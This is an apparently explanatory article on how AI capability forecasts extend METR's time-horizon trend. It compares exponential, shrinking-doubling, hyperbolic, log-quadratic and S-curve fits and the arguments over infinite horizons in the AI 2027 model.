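# Choosing superexponential growth curves and their parameters in AI capability forecasts

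## The forecast, the measure and the trend it extends

Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are trend projections. A forecaster takes a quantity that researchers have measured in successive AI systems, fits a curve to it, and extends the curve to a level that stands for a milestone, such as an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company. The forecast is the date when the curve reaches that level. Since 2025 the quantity has usually been the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, most often 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it.

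The forecaster therefore needs a measure, its present value, a curve and a threshold. Only the present value is close to an observation. The threshold (for this measure, the *threshold horizon*) is a judgement, because nobody has yet measured the time horizon of an AI that has automated all of a company's coding. The curve is also partly a judgement, because past data rule out some shapes but leave many others open.

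### Exponential growth and the date formula

The simplest curve is *exponential growth*, in which every doubling takes equally long. Call the time horizon at the start of the forecast H0 (the *present time horizon*) and the length of one doubling T0 (the *doubling time*). After a time t the horizon is H0 × 2^(t/T0). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the wait:

t = T0 × log2(threshold / H0)

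The logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings still to come. Suppose that AI systems can now manage one-hour tasks and the forecaster places the milestone at 64 hours. The milestone is then six doublings away, which would take two years at four months per doubling and three and a half years at seven. An error in T0 changes the whole wait in proportion, while an error in H0 moves the date by a fixed amount. If the true present horizon is two hours, for example, only five doublings remain, and with a four-month doubling time the milestone comes four months sooner.

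Charts of time horizons nearly always use a *logarithmic scale*, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one minute to ten is as tall as the step from ten minutes to a hundred. A straight line on such a chart means exponential growth, as Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Growth is *superexponential* if later doublings take less time than earlier ones, which makes the line bend upwards. Many different curves fit this definition. If the first doubling in the example took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the six doublings would take a little under 19 months instead of 24.

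Some forecasts plot the horizon against *effective compute* instead of time. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A company that doubles its training computation and finds algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute. To give a date, such a forecast also needs a projection of how fast effective compute will grow.

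### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the data come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method.

METR began with 170 tasks that a program can score. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering. METR timed contracted professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (an average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the effect of one very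 slow attempt). The researchers used their own estimates for the 21 tasks that had no such timings.

Each AI model next attempted every task about eight times, inside software that gave it tools and let it work step by step. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. To the results for each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for a probability that falls as tasks get longer:

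p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the task's length in human time, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It also determines the 80% horizon, which with natural logarithms is shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with almost the same doubling time (204 days against 207). Requiring 80% reliability at the same threshold therefore delays the forecast date by a little over two doubling times but barely changes the trend's slope.

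The last step is a linear regression of log h on each frontier model's release date. The slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

The logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, but this may not be true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed through the two-to-30-minute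 range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth recorded in that period may come from using human time as the measure.

### The trend from 2019 to 2026

METR first published the method in March 2025, and it became famous for the finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the version that Kwa and colleagues extended to OpenAI's o3, the doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, which is between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The date formula gives a date within that range, because going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, which at 207 days each, counting from o3's release in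 April 2025, end around the close of 2028. But o3 lay well above the long-run line, and the paper raised the possibility that growth had sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier suite. METR reported three doubling times, depending on where the data start. The yearly factors in the table are calculated from these doubling times, as is the last column, which applies the date formula to the increase from 16 hours to a working month.

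| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The figure for 2019 onwards still uses the old suite's values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, put the current pace at about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Even among people who agree on a pure exponential, the choice of starting year for the trend more than doubles the predicted time to reach a given horizon.

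The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and this shift alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Errors in the human timings seem to affect the slope less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) kept the same tasks but varied their lengths to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried and tasks with only an estimated time. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, though counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals had taken on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the slope.

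METR's January table, which uses Time Horizon 1.1, gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These values predate METR's 3 March 2026 correction of a mistake in its curve fitting. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours according to Lee. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. When METR added that entry, it posted a notice on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

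METR published further measurements on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new plot includes tasks far longer than any in the old suite, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially on it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, inferred from Anthropic's internal capability index that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

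### What the number stands for

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long a person would take, and an AI is typically several times faster on tasks that it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR wants a long task to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since people could share them out.

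The human in the definition is a newcomer to the project, as METR's contractors were, with the right skills but no knowledge of the project itself. When Kwa and colleagues gave such contractors a few repairs to make in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The tasks also have clear instructions and a score that a program can compute. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. In the November round, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

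Ramez Naam argues from this kind of gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, he finds 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By his estimate, benchmarks imply horizons 33 and 41 times longer. The newcomer effect could explain much of that gap. If the two companies' figures are times for experienced insiders, METR's factor of 5 to 18 reduces the gap to a factor of between two and eight, though METR's factor rests on a small set of repairs. A constant gap would also delay a forecast by less than it first appears to, since even a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would be a bigger problem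 for forecasts, because real-world horizons would then have a slower trend of their own and the benchmark's doubling time would be the wrong one to extend.

### The two main forecasts

The best-known forecasts that use the time horizon come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its AI 2027 timelines model of April 2025 accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The model estimates when companies will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does all of an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its human programmers. The project's chart of the scenario's fast path, which Naam reproduces, showed AI systems completing tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. By comparison, Todd's 30 to 40 hours is about one working week.

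The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced it. It forecasts an *automated coder*, which also does all the coding but need not be faster or cheaper, and then simulates how much AI speeds up AI research on the way to systems that surpass people at everything. The project has revised its dates several times since. Its latest update followed a METR report of 5 November 2026, which estimated that progress at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. The project thinks an AI that can fully automate AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the update in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance somewhat below one half. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems, in 2027 "after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI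 safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

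## The candidate curves and their formulas

An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, and each of the other curves that forecasters use assumes a different pattern of change in the doubling time. A curve has a *finite-time singularity*, a date at which it reaches infinity, if its doubling times shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is finite. For example, doublings that take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … years add up to 2 years, so the curve reaches infinity after 2 years. Doublings that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … years also shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve has no singularity.

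The table compares seven candidates, with t and H0 as in the date formula.

| Curve | Formula for H(t) | Parameters | Doubling time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H0 × 2^(t/T0) | H0, T0 | Constant | No |
| Shrinking doublings | H0 × [1 − (1 − d)t/T0]^(ln 2/ln d) | H0, T0, d | Each is d times the last | Yes, at T0/(1 − d) |
| Hyperbolic power law | C/(ts − t)^q | C, ts, q | Proportional to the time left before ts | Yes, at ts |
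| Log-quadratic | H0 × 2^(Bt + At²) | H0, A, B | Shortens; doublings per year rise by a fixed amount each year | No |
| Double exponential | H0 × 2^((e^(ct) − 1)/(cT0)) | H0, T0, c | Falls by a fixed percentage each year | No |
| Exponential with a break | H0 × 2^(t/T1) up to the break at tb; then H(tb) × 2^((t − tb)/T2) | H0, T1, T2, tb | Changes once, from T1 to T2 | No |
| Saturating S-curve | L/(1 + e^(−k(t − tm))) | L, k, tm | Lengthens without limit | No; levels off at L |

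### Deriving the shrinking-doublings curve

The AI 2027 timelines model gave roughly 40% of its probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Its write-up described this rule only in words, and the pseudonymous physicist titotal worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

Let d be the *doubling factor*, the ratio of each doubling's length to that of the doubling before, so that a 10% reduction means d = 0.9. The first doubling takes T0, the second takes d × T0 and the third takes d² × T0. The time for n doublings is therefore

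t = T0 × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1))

Multiplying both sides by d moves every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original line cancels everything except the first term and the last, which leaves t(1 − d) = T0(1 − d^n), or

t = T0 × (1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

This line gives the time that a chosen number of doublings takes. A forecast needs the reverse, the number of doublings by a chosen time. Rearranging gives d^n = 1 − (1 − d)t/T0, and taking logarithms gives

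n = ln[1 − (1 − d)t/T0] / ln d

After n doublings the time horizon is H0 × 2^n. Since 2^(ln x/ln d) is the same number as x^(ln 2/ln d), the result is

H(t) = H0 × [1 − (1 − d)t/T0]^(ln 2/ln d)

When d is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and so is the exponent. The bracket starts at 1 and falls linearly to zero at t = T0/(1 − d). Because the exponent is negative, the time horizon becomes infinite at that date, which does not depend on H0.

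The model's central values were an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling of 4.5 months and d = 0.9. With t in months the curve is

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The curve gives 1.9 hours after one year, 38 hours after two, and about 9,900 hours, or five years of full-time work, after three. It gives more than nine million years of work after 44 months and reaches infinity after 45.

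When titotal put a date in 2030 into the formula, the result was −2542 − 11372i, a complex number. By then t is greater than 45 months, so the bracket is negative, and a negative number raised to a power that is not a whole number has no real value. Even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total, so no number of doublings takes 50. Algebraically, d^n would have to be negative, which is impossible for a positive d and a real n. An even whole-number exponent, such as −6, would hide the problem because the formula would then give positive time horizons after the singularity, falling year by year, that are just as meaningless.

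The same formula covers slower growth. As d approaches 1, it becomes the ordinary exponential. When d is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the bracket grows instead of shrinking. With d = 1.1, H rises as roughly the seventh power of the bracket, so it never becomes infinite and eventually grows more slowly than any exponential.

### The same curve as a hyperbola

The hyperbola C/(ts − t) grows slowly when t is far below the date ts and without limit as t approaches ts. Raising the denominator to a power q gives the hyperbolic power law, C/(ts − t)^q. Physicists use this form for quantities that diverge near a phase transition, with exponents usually not far from 1.

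Discussions of AI forecasts usually treat this curve and the shrinking-doublings curve as separate proposals, but they are one family. Write ts for the singularity date T0/(1 − d). The bracket in the shrinking-doublings formula is then (ts − t)/ts, and the formula becomes

H(t) = H0 × ts^q/(ts − t)^q, with q = −ln 2/ln d

This is the hyperbolic power law with C = H0 × ts^q, and q gives d = 2^(−1/q). On any hyperbolic power law, every doubling takes the same fraction, 1 − d, of the time left before the singularity. In the example, the first doubling takes 4.5 of the remaining 45 months and the second takes 4.05 of the remaining 40.5, which is 10% each time.

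A doubling factor of d = 0.9 gives q of about 6.6, and d = 0.95 gives about 13.5. The plain hyperbola, q = 1, needs d = 0.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Between these, q = 2 needs d of about 0.71, and q = 3 needs about 0.79. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the plain hyperbola reaches infinity after 9 months, compared with 45 months for d = 0.9.

The exponent q also determines how strongly the level reached feeds back into growth. On a hyperbolic power law, the growth rate at any moment is q/(ts − t), which equals q × (H/C)^(1/q), so it depends only on the level already reached. Doubling the level doubles the growth rate when q is 1, but raises it by only 11% when q is 6.6, as in AI 2027's curve. That curve is therefore a mild member of the family, even though it has a singularity.

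Reports of how well "a hyperbola" fits the data therefore mean little unless they give q. Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve fitted their time horizons poorly, whereas titotal fitted the shrinking-doublings curve to METR's data and found that it fitted closely. In that fit, the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later doubling takes 8.38% less time than the one before, so q is about 7.9. If Kwa and colleagues held q at 1, as the word "hyperbolic" often implies, the two results do not conflict.

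### Acceleration without a singularity

A curve can be superexponential and still give a finite time horizon at every date. The *log-quadratic* curve is the simplest example. An exponential makes the logarithm of H a straight line in t, and adding a term in t² bends the line upwards:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(Bt + At²)

The number of doublings per year is B + 2At, so it rises by 2A every year. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but only finitely many fit into any finite period. The time needed for n doublings grows roughly as the square root of n.

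titotal used this curve, under the name "quadexp", as a counterexample to AI 2027's curve. Fitted to METR's data with t in years, it had H0 = 9.5 minutes, B = 2.17 and A = 0.1. With those values, the time horizon doubles every five and a half months at the start and about every three months ten years later. The shrinking-doublings fit also starts at 9.5 minutes but becomes infinite after 4.6 years, when the log-quadratic fit gives about 700 hours, or four working months. Both fits have three parameters and match the past data closely.

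With titotal's values, the log-quadratic curve's growth rate is zero about eleven years before the start, and at earlier dates time horizons shrink over time under the formula. A forecaster who uses the curve is claiming only that it holds over a limited range, much like a forecaster who uses a curve with a future singularity.

The word "quadratic" can mislead because it may refer to the logarithm of the time horizon instead of the time horizon itself. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, compares a "linear" trajectory, which is ordinary exponential growth, with a "quadratic" one. The paper's 95% interval for when the time horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 on the linear trajectory and July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic one.

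The *double exponential* accelerates more sharply. Kwa and colleagues set the logarithm of the time horizon equal to a constant plus an exponential function of the release date. In the table's version, the doubling time is T0 × e^(−ct), so it falls by a fixed percentage per year. If it fell by a fixed percentage per doubling instead, the curve would have a singularity, because the reductions would come more often as the doublings got shorter. The double exponential has no singularity because its doubling time shrinks at a steady yearly rate.

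Under the double exponential, the nth doubling occurs at t = ln(1 + cT0n)/c. Later doubling times therefore shrink roughly in the pattern 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum has no limit, so the curve has no singularity. When c is very small, e^(ct) is close to 1 + ct and the formula reduces to the exponential, so Kwa and colleagues call the double exponential strictly more expressive. The extra freedom also makes it easier to fit noise, and with only 12 frontier models they kept to the exponential.

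An *exponential with a break* has one doubling time before a certain date and a shorter one after it. It would suit a one-off cause, such as a new training method that permanently raised the pace. The curve is superexponential across the break but a plain exponential on either side. A smooth curve fitted across the break would bend upwards and, if extended, would project further acceleration even though the acceleration had ended. For a forecast that starts after the break, only the present horizon and the new doubling time matter. titotal's version, called "new normal", excludes the earlier data points.

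A break can also join two different kinds of curve. In a June 2025 update to the AI 2027 model, most simulations began with exponential growth and switched to shrinking doublings once the time horizon passed a randomly chosen level. The singularity then comes T0/(1 − d) after the switch. Suppose the switch comes at 0.045 of a working month, or about 7.5 hours, which is one of the levels that titotal reports. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, growth stays exponential for 22 months, and the singularity moves from month 45 to month 67. titotal objected that the write-up contained no argument for why the acceleration should start late.

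### Levelling off

The *saturating S-curve* starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling L. It has the same logistic shape that METR uses for success rates, but here it describes the time horizon H as a function of the date. The growth rate is k × (1 − H/L). While H is far below the ceiling, the growth rate is close to k, which means a doubling time of about ln 2/k. At the midpoint, when H is half of L, the growth rate has halved and the doubling time is twice as long. If the ceiling is below the threshold horizon, the curve never reaches the threshold and gives no forecast date.

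Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Well before the midpoint, the formula is close to L × e^(k(t − tm)), so doubling L and making the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues therefore thought it essentially impossible to predict a plateau before any levelling off appears in the data. titotal's "last gasp" S-curve had a ceiling of ten hours, which titotal described as arbitrary.

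*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's 50% time horizons, with the ceiling, steepness and midpoint as free parameters. Its stated aim is to estimate the inflection point, where the time horizon gains the most hours per year, rather than to forecast accurately. The doubling time on an S-curve lengthens from the beginning, so growth starts to slow on a logarithmic chart before the inflection point.

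### Precedents in population and economic output

Forecasts with a finite-time singularity are older than the debate about AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a hyperbolic power law for world population in the journal *Science*. They fitted it to estimates covering about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is almost exactly 1, so each doubling of the population took about half as long as the one before. The formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

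World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Under the formula, the growth rate keeps rising and reaches 3.7% a year by 2000. The formula's population totals still stayed roughly right for three decades after the actual acceleration ended. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion people, about 12% more than the true figure of a little over six billion. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, when the true figure was about 7.8 billion. A time-horizon curve could also match the latest level long after its growth rate had become wrong, so the lengths of recent doublings are a better check on it.

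In 2020, David Roodman applied the idea to economic output, using estimates of gross world product that go back to 10,000 BCE. In his model, as in the hyperbolic power law, the growth rate depends on a power of the level, but he adds random shocks. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for the date of infinite output instead of a single date, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not take infinite output literally. Kwa and colleagues cite his work as an example of how uncertain such models' forecasts often are, but they add that wide uncertainty may be appropriate for a long-range forecast.

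An infinite population or economy is physically impossible, but an infinite time horizon need not be. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to complete tasks of any length at the required success rate would have one by definition. Their argument supports a singularity at some date if such an AI ever exists, but it does not single out the hyperbolic power law, or any value of q, as the path to that date.

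### When a formula with a singularity is still usable

A formula can fail at one point and be accurate elsewhere, so a singularity alone is not enough reason to reject a curve. titotal accepts this defence in principle, and notes that the AI 2027 model stopped using the curve once the time horizon reached the threshold. Whether the defence works depends on how close the threshold is to the singularity. If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, then after n doublings a fraction d^n of the original time to the singularity remains. After ten doublings, 35% remains with d = 0.9, but only 0.1% remains on a plain hyperbola, where d = 0.5.

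One way to test the defence is to replace the curve with a superexponential curve that has no singularity and see how far the date moves. The next table compares four curves that start at a time horizon of 15 minutes and take 4.5 months to double the first time. The second doubling takes 4.05 months on the three superexponential curves. The entries are the months each curve takes to reach each time horizon, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

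| Time horizon | Exponential | Log-quadratic | Double exponential | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours (about 1.5 months of work) | 45.0 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| 10 years of work | 73.3 | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.9 |
| 1,000 years of work | 103.2 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 41.0 |

One of the AI 2027 model's two main forecasters puts the threshold at about 1.5 months of work, and the other puts it at ten years. At the lower threshold, the choice among the three superexponential curves moves the date by less than four months, so the singularity has little effect on the forecast. At the higher threshold, the choice moves the date by ten months, which is more than a quarter of the wait on the shrinking-doublings curve. Beyond ten years of work, the formula's results are hard to believe. Going from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 would take about five weeks,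 and the next tenfold gain would take less than four.

The three curves agree this well at the lower threshold only because they share their first two doublings, and separate fits to past data may not share them. The first doubling takes 4.6 months on titotal's shrinking-doublings fit and 5.4 months on the log-quadratic fit, which also accelerates much more slowly. The shrinking-doublings fit reaches 1.5 months of work after 2.8 years and the log-quadratic fit after 4.1 years, a gap of 16 months at a threshold well short of the singularity.

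## Why time horizons might grow faster than exponentially

The AI Futures Project favours superexponential curves mainly because of what a time horizon measures, and gives little weight to past data. In the project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 model's two main forecasters, argues that a capable enough AI would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. He also argues that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so later doublings require less new learning than earlier ones. Neither argument assumes that AI speeds up its own development, which would make time horizons grow even faster.

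Lifland now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, up from 45% in the April 2025 model. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he recalls also giving 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth in that model. He suspected even then that growth should be superexponential, but he saw little empirical support and knew that many people disagreed.

### The infinite-horizon argument

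An AI's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. Lifland expects that an AI will eventually be better than human programmers at coding tasks of every length, on the premise that people are not near the limit of coding ability. If such an AI's success rate stays above 80% at every length, its time horizon is infinite.

If developers ever build an AI with an infinite time horizon, they will have trained it with a finite amount of effective compute. On an exponential curve, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a finite amount of compute always gives a finite horizon. To reach an infinite horizon, the real curve must therefore steepen at some stage and become vertical at a finite level of compute. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument with dates in place of compute.

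If the premises of the infinite-horizon argument are true, its conclusion follows, but that conclusion is only about the end of the curve. Growth could stay exponential until just before the superhuman AI appears and then jump. In the previous section's example, the exponential curve reaches ten years of work after 73 months, and the curve with shrinking doublings reaches it after 37. The argument is compatible with both dates, because the jump could come after the exponential has passed ten years.

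Lifland thinks a sudden jump is unlikely. He expects AI systems to improve gradually on the longest tasks, so the curve bends well before it becomes vertical. That is plausible, but it is a separate judgement about how AI will develop, and it does not determine when the bend starts or how sharp it is. When Filan asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 rather than, say, 2053, Lifland said the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

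The argument also does not determine which formula to use, because even the log-quadratic curve and the double exponential, which never reach infinity, could be accurate up to the threshold horizon.

### Human time and intrinsic difficulty

titotal finds infinite horizons unreasonable. Taken literally, titotal writes, an infinite time horizon would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time, and a person with an unimaginably large but finite number of years could achieve a great deal. This misreads the definition. Every task in question has a finite length, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. An infinite horizon means only that the AI's success rate stays above the required level however long the tasks become.

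A more serious disagreement concerns what makes a task long. METR's measure is *human-relative*, meaning that a task's length is the time it takes people who succeed at it. An alternative is to measure *intrinsic* difficulty, such as the number of steps or subtasks. On an intrinsic scale, an infinite horizon seems impossible, because some tasks would be too hard for any AI. On the human-relative scale, a problem that no person could ever solve has no completion time, so it cannot limit an AI's horizon. To have an infinite horizon on that scale, an AI needs only to match what people can do, at the required success rate.

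Lifland's argument applies to the human-relative scale. He sees the appeal of an intrinsic scale but knows of no precise version that a forecaster could extrapolate to a recognisable level of capability. METR's data also come from timing people, so their trend may not hold on an intrinsic scale.

He adds two conditions that METR does not impose. The AI must finish as quickly as the median person who does similar work at the AI company. Its share of the computing power that the company devotes to automated work must also be no larger than the share of the company's programmers that the task would occupy. The AI therefore gets more time and computation for longer tasks, which affects whether its success rate has to fall as tasks get longer.

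Even on the human-relative scale, an AI can be better than people without succeeding 80% of the time. Filan gives an extreme case in which only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and those who can take an hour. An AI that succeeds on 30% of such tasks is far better than people, yet its 50% horizon is below an hour. This is because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes the people who succeed, regardless of how many fail.

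Lifland replied that METR had not seen large numbers of people fail. But Kwa and colleagues report that only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the tasks in their two longer-task suites succeeded. An AI could do much better than that and still fall short of an 80% success rate. The original AI 2027 write-up, in a passage that titotal quotes, similarly said it was unclear whether superhuman systems would ever have infinite horizons, because METR grades AI systems on their absolute success rate.

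Lifland now prefers a definition under which a typical programmer always finishes eventually, because someone with unlimited time could try every possible strategy. This removes most of the gap between beating people and completing every task. But the argument then concerns a different quantity from the one METR measured, even though the forecast still takes its starting point and doubling time from METR's data.

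### Success rates on very long tasks

Today's AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. Lifland considers three ways in which the success rate of a superhuman AI could vary with task length:

| Success rate as tasks get longer | 80% time horizon | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Infinite | The AI has more time and computation on longer tasks, and its advantage over people is largest there |
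| Falls but levels off above 80% | Infinite | The AI does best on short tasks but still meets the standard at every length |
| Falls below 80% at some enormous length | Finite but extremely large | A small chance of failure keeps accumulating |

He thinks an infinite horizon is substantially more likely than a finite one, though he does not dismiss the finite case. METR's logistic formula cannot describe an AI with an infinite horizon, because the success rate it gives approaches zero as tasks get longer whenever β, the steepness of the curve, is above zero.

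Lifland expects the logistic curves of successive models to become flatter on the way there, which would raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon in METR's results. There is little sign of this so far. The two horizons had almost the same doubling time in Kwa and colleagues' data, so the ratio was roughly steady, and Lifland told AXRP that the flattening was perhaps not happening yet.

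Extremely large but finite horizons also give some support to superexponential growth, as the original write-up suggested, but the support is weak. Going from 16 hours to a million years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 27 doublings. With plain exponential growth, that would take nine years at four months per doubling, or a little over 14 years at METR's long-run pace of 196 days. An enormous horizon therefore requires acceleration only if the superhuman AI arrives sooner than plain exponential growth would allow.

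To test his intuition, Lifland imagines human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. If their performance had no element of chance, they would finish every task that they could already do, only sooner. They would then succeed at every length and have an infinite horizon. Real programmers sometimes follow an unlucky path and run out of time. Let p be the chance that one attempt at normal speed succeeds. The faster programmer has time for 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the programmer can recognise a success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

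1 − (1 − p)^100

If p = 0.02, the result is 87%. Reaching 80% requires a p of only about 0.016, so 80% is still achievable on a task that an ordinary programmer fails 98 times in 100. At a million times normal speed, the required p falls to about 0.0000016. Lifland took the exercise as evidence for infinite horizons.

Whether he is right depends on how p changes with task length. If p stays above 0.016 however long the task, 100 attempts are always enough. If p falls towards zero, any fixed number of attempts will be too few for long enough tasks. Lifland guesses that the faster programmers' success rate might even rise with task length, because good and bad luck could average out over a long project, but he is not confident of this.

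### A constant rate of fatal errors

The best-developed case for p falling towards zero comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. The agent's 50% horizon is its half-life.

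An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row, about a 3% chance of completing a five-day week, and about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a month of 20 working days. Its 80% horizon is roughly a third of a day.

If an agent has a fixed chance per minute of making an error it can't recover from, halving that error rate doubles every time horizon. Ord points out that an error rate that halves every seven months would produce METR's seven-month doubling time at any success level. Superexponential growth would need each halving to take less time than the last, and an infinite horizon would need the error rate to be exactly zero.

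The same model weakens the sped-up-programmer example. Suppose that an ordinary programmer has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, and that this chance halves with each extra day of task length. With a hundred attempts, the programmer's 80% horizon is only six days, and with a million it is 19 days, so restarting a long project from the beginning is a poor way to deal with errors.

Checking the work along the way extends the horizon far more. If the programmer working at 100 times normal speed can check each day's work perfectly and repeat it up to 100 times, the chance of failing on any one day is 1 in 2^100. The 80% horizon is then more than 10^29 days, which is finite but unlimited in practice. But if one day in every thousand contains a fatal mistake that the check misses, the horizon is only 223 days, or about a working year. In this model, the rate of undetected errors limits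 very long tasks, so extremely long horizons depend on whether AI systems learn to catch nearly all their mistakes.

#### Whether errors become rarer as a task goes on

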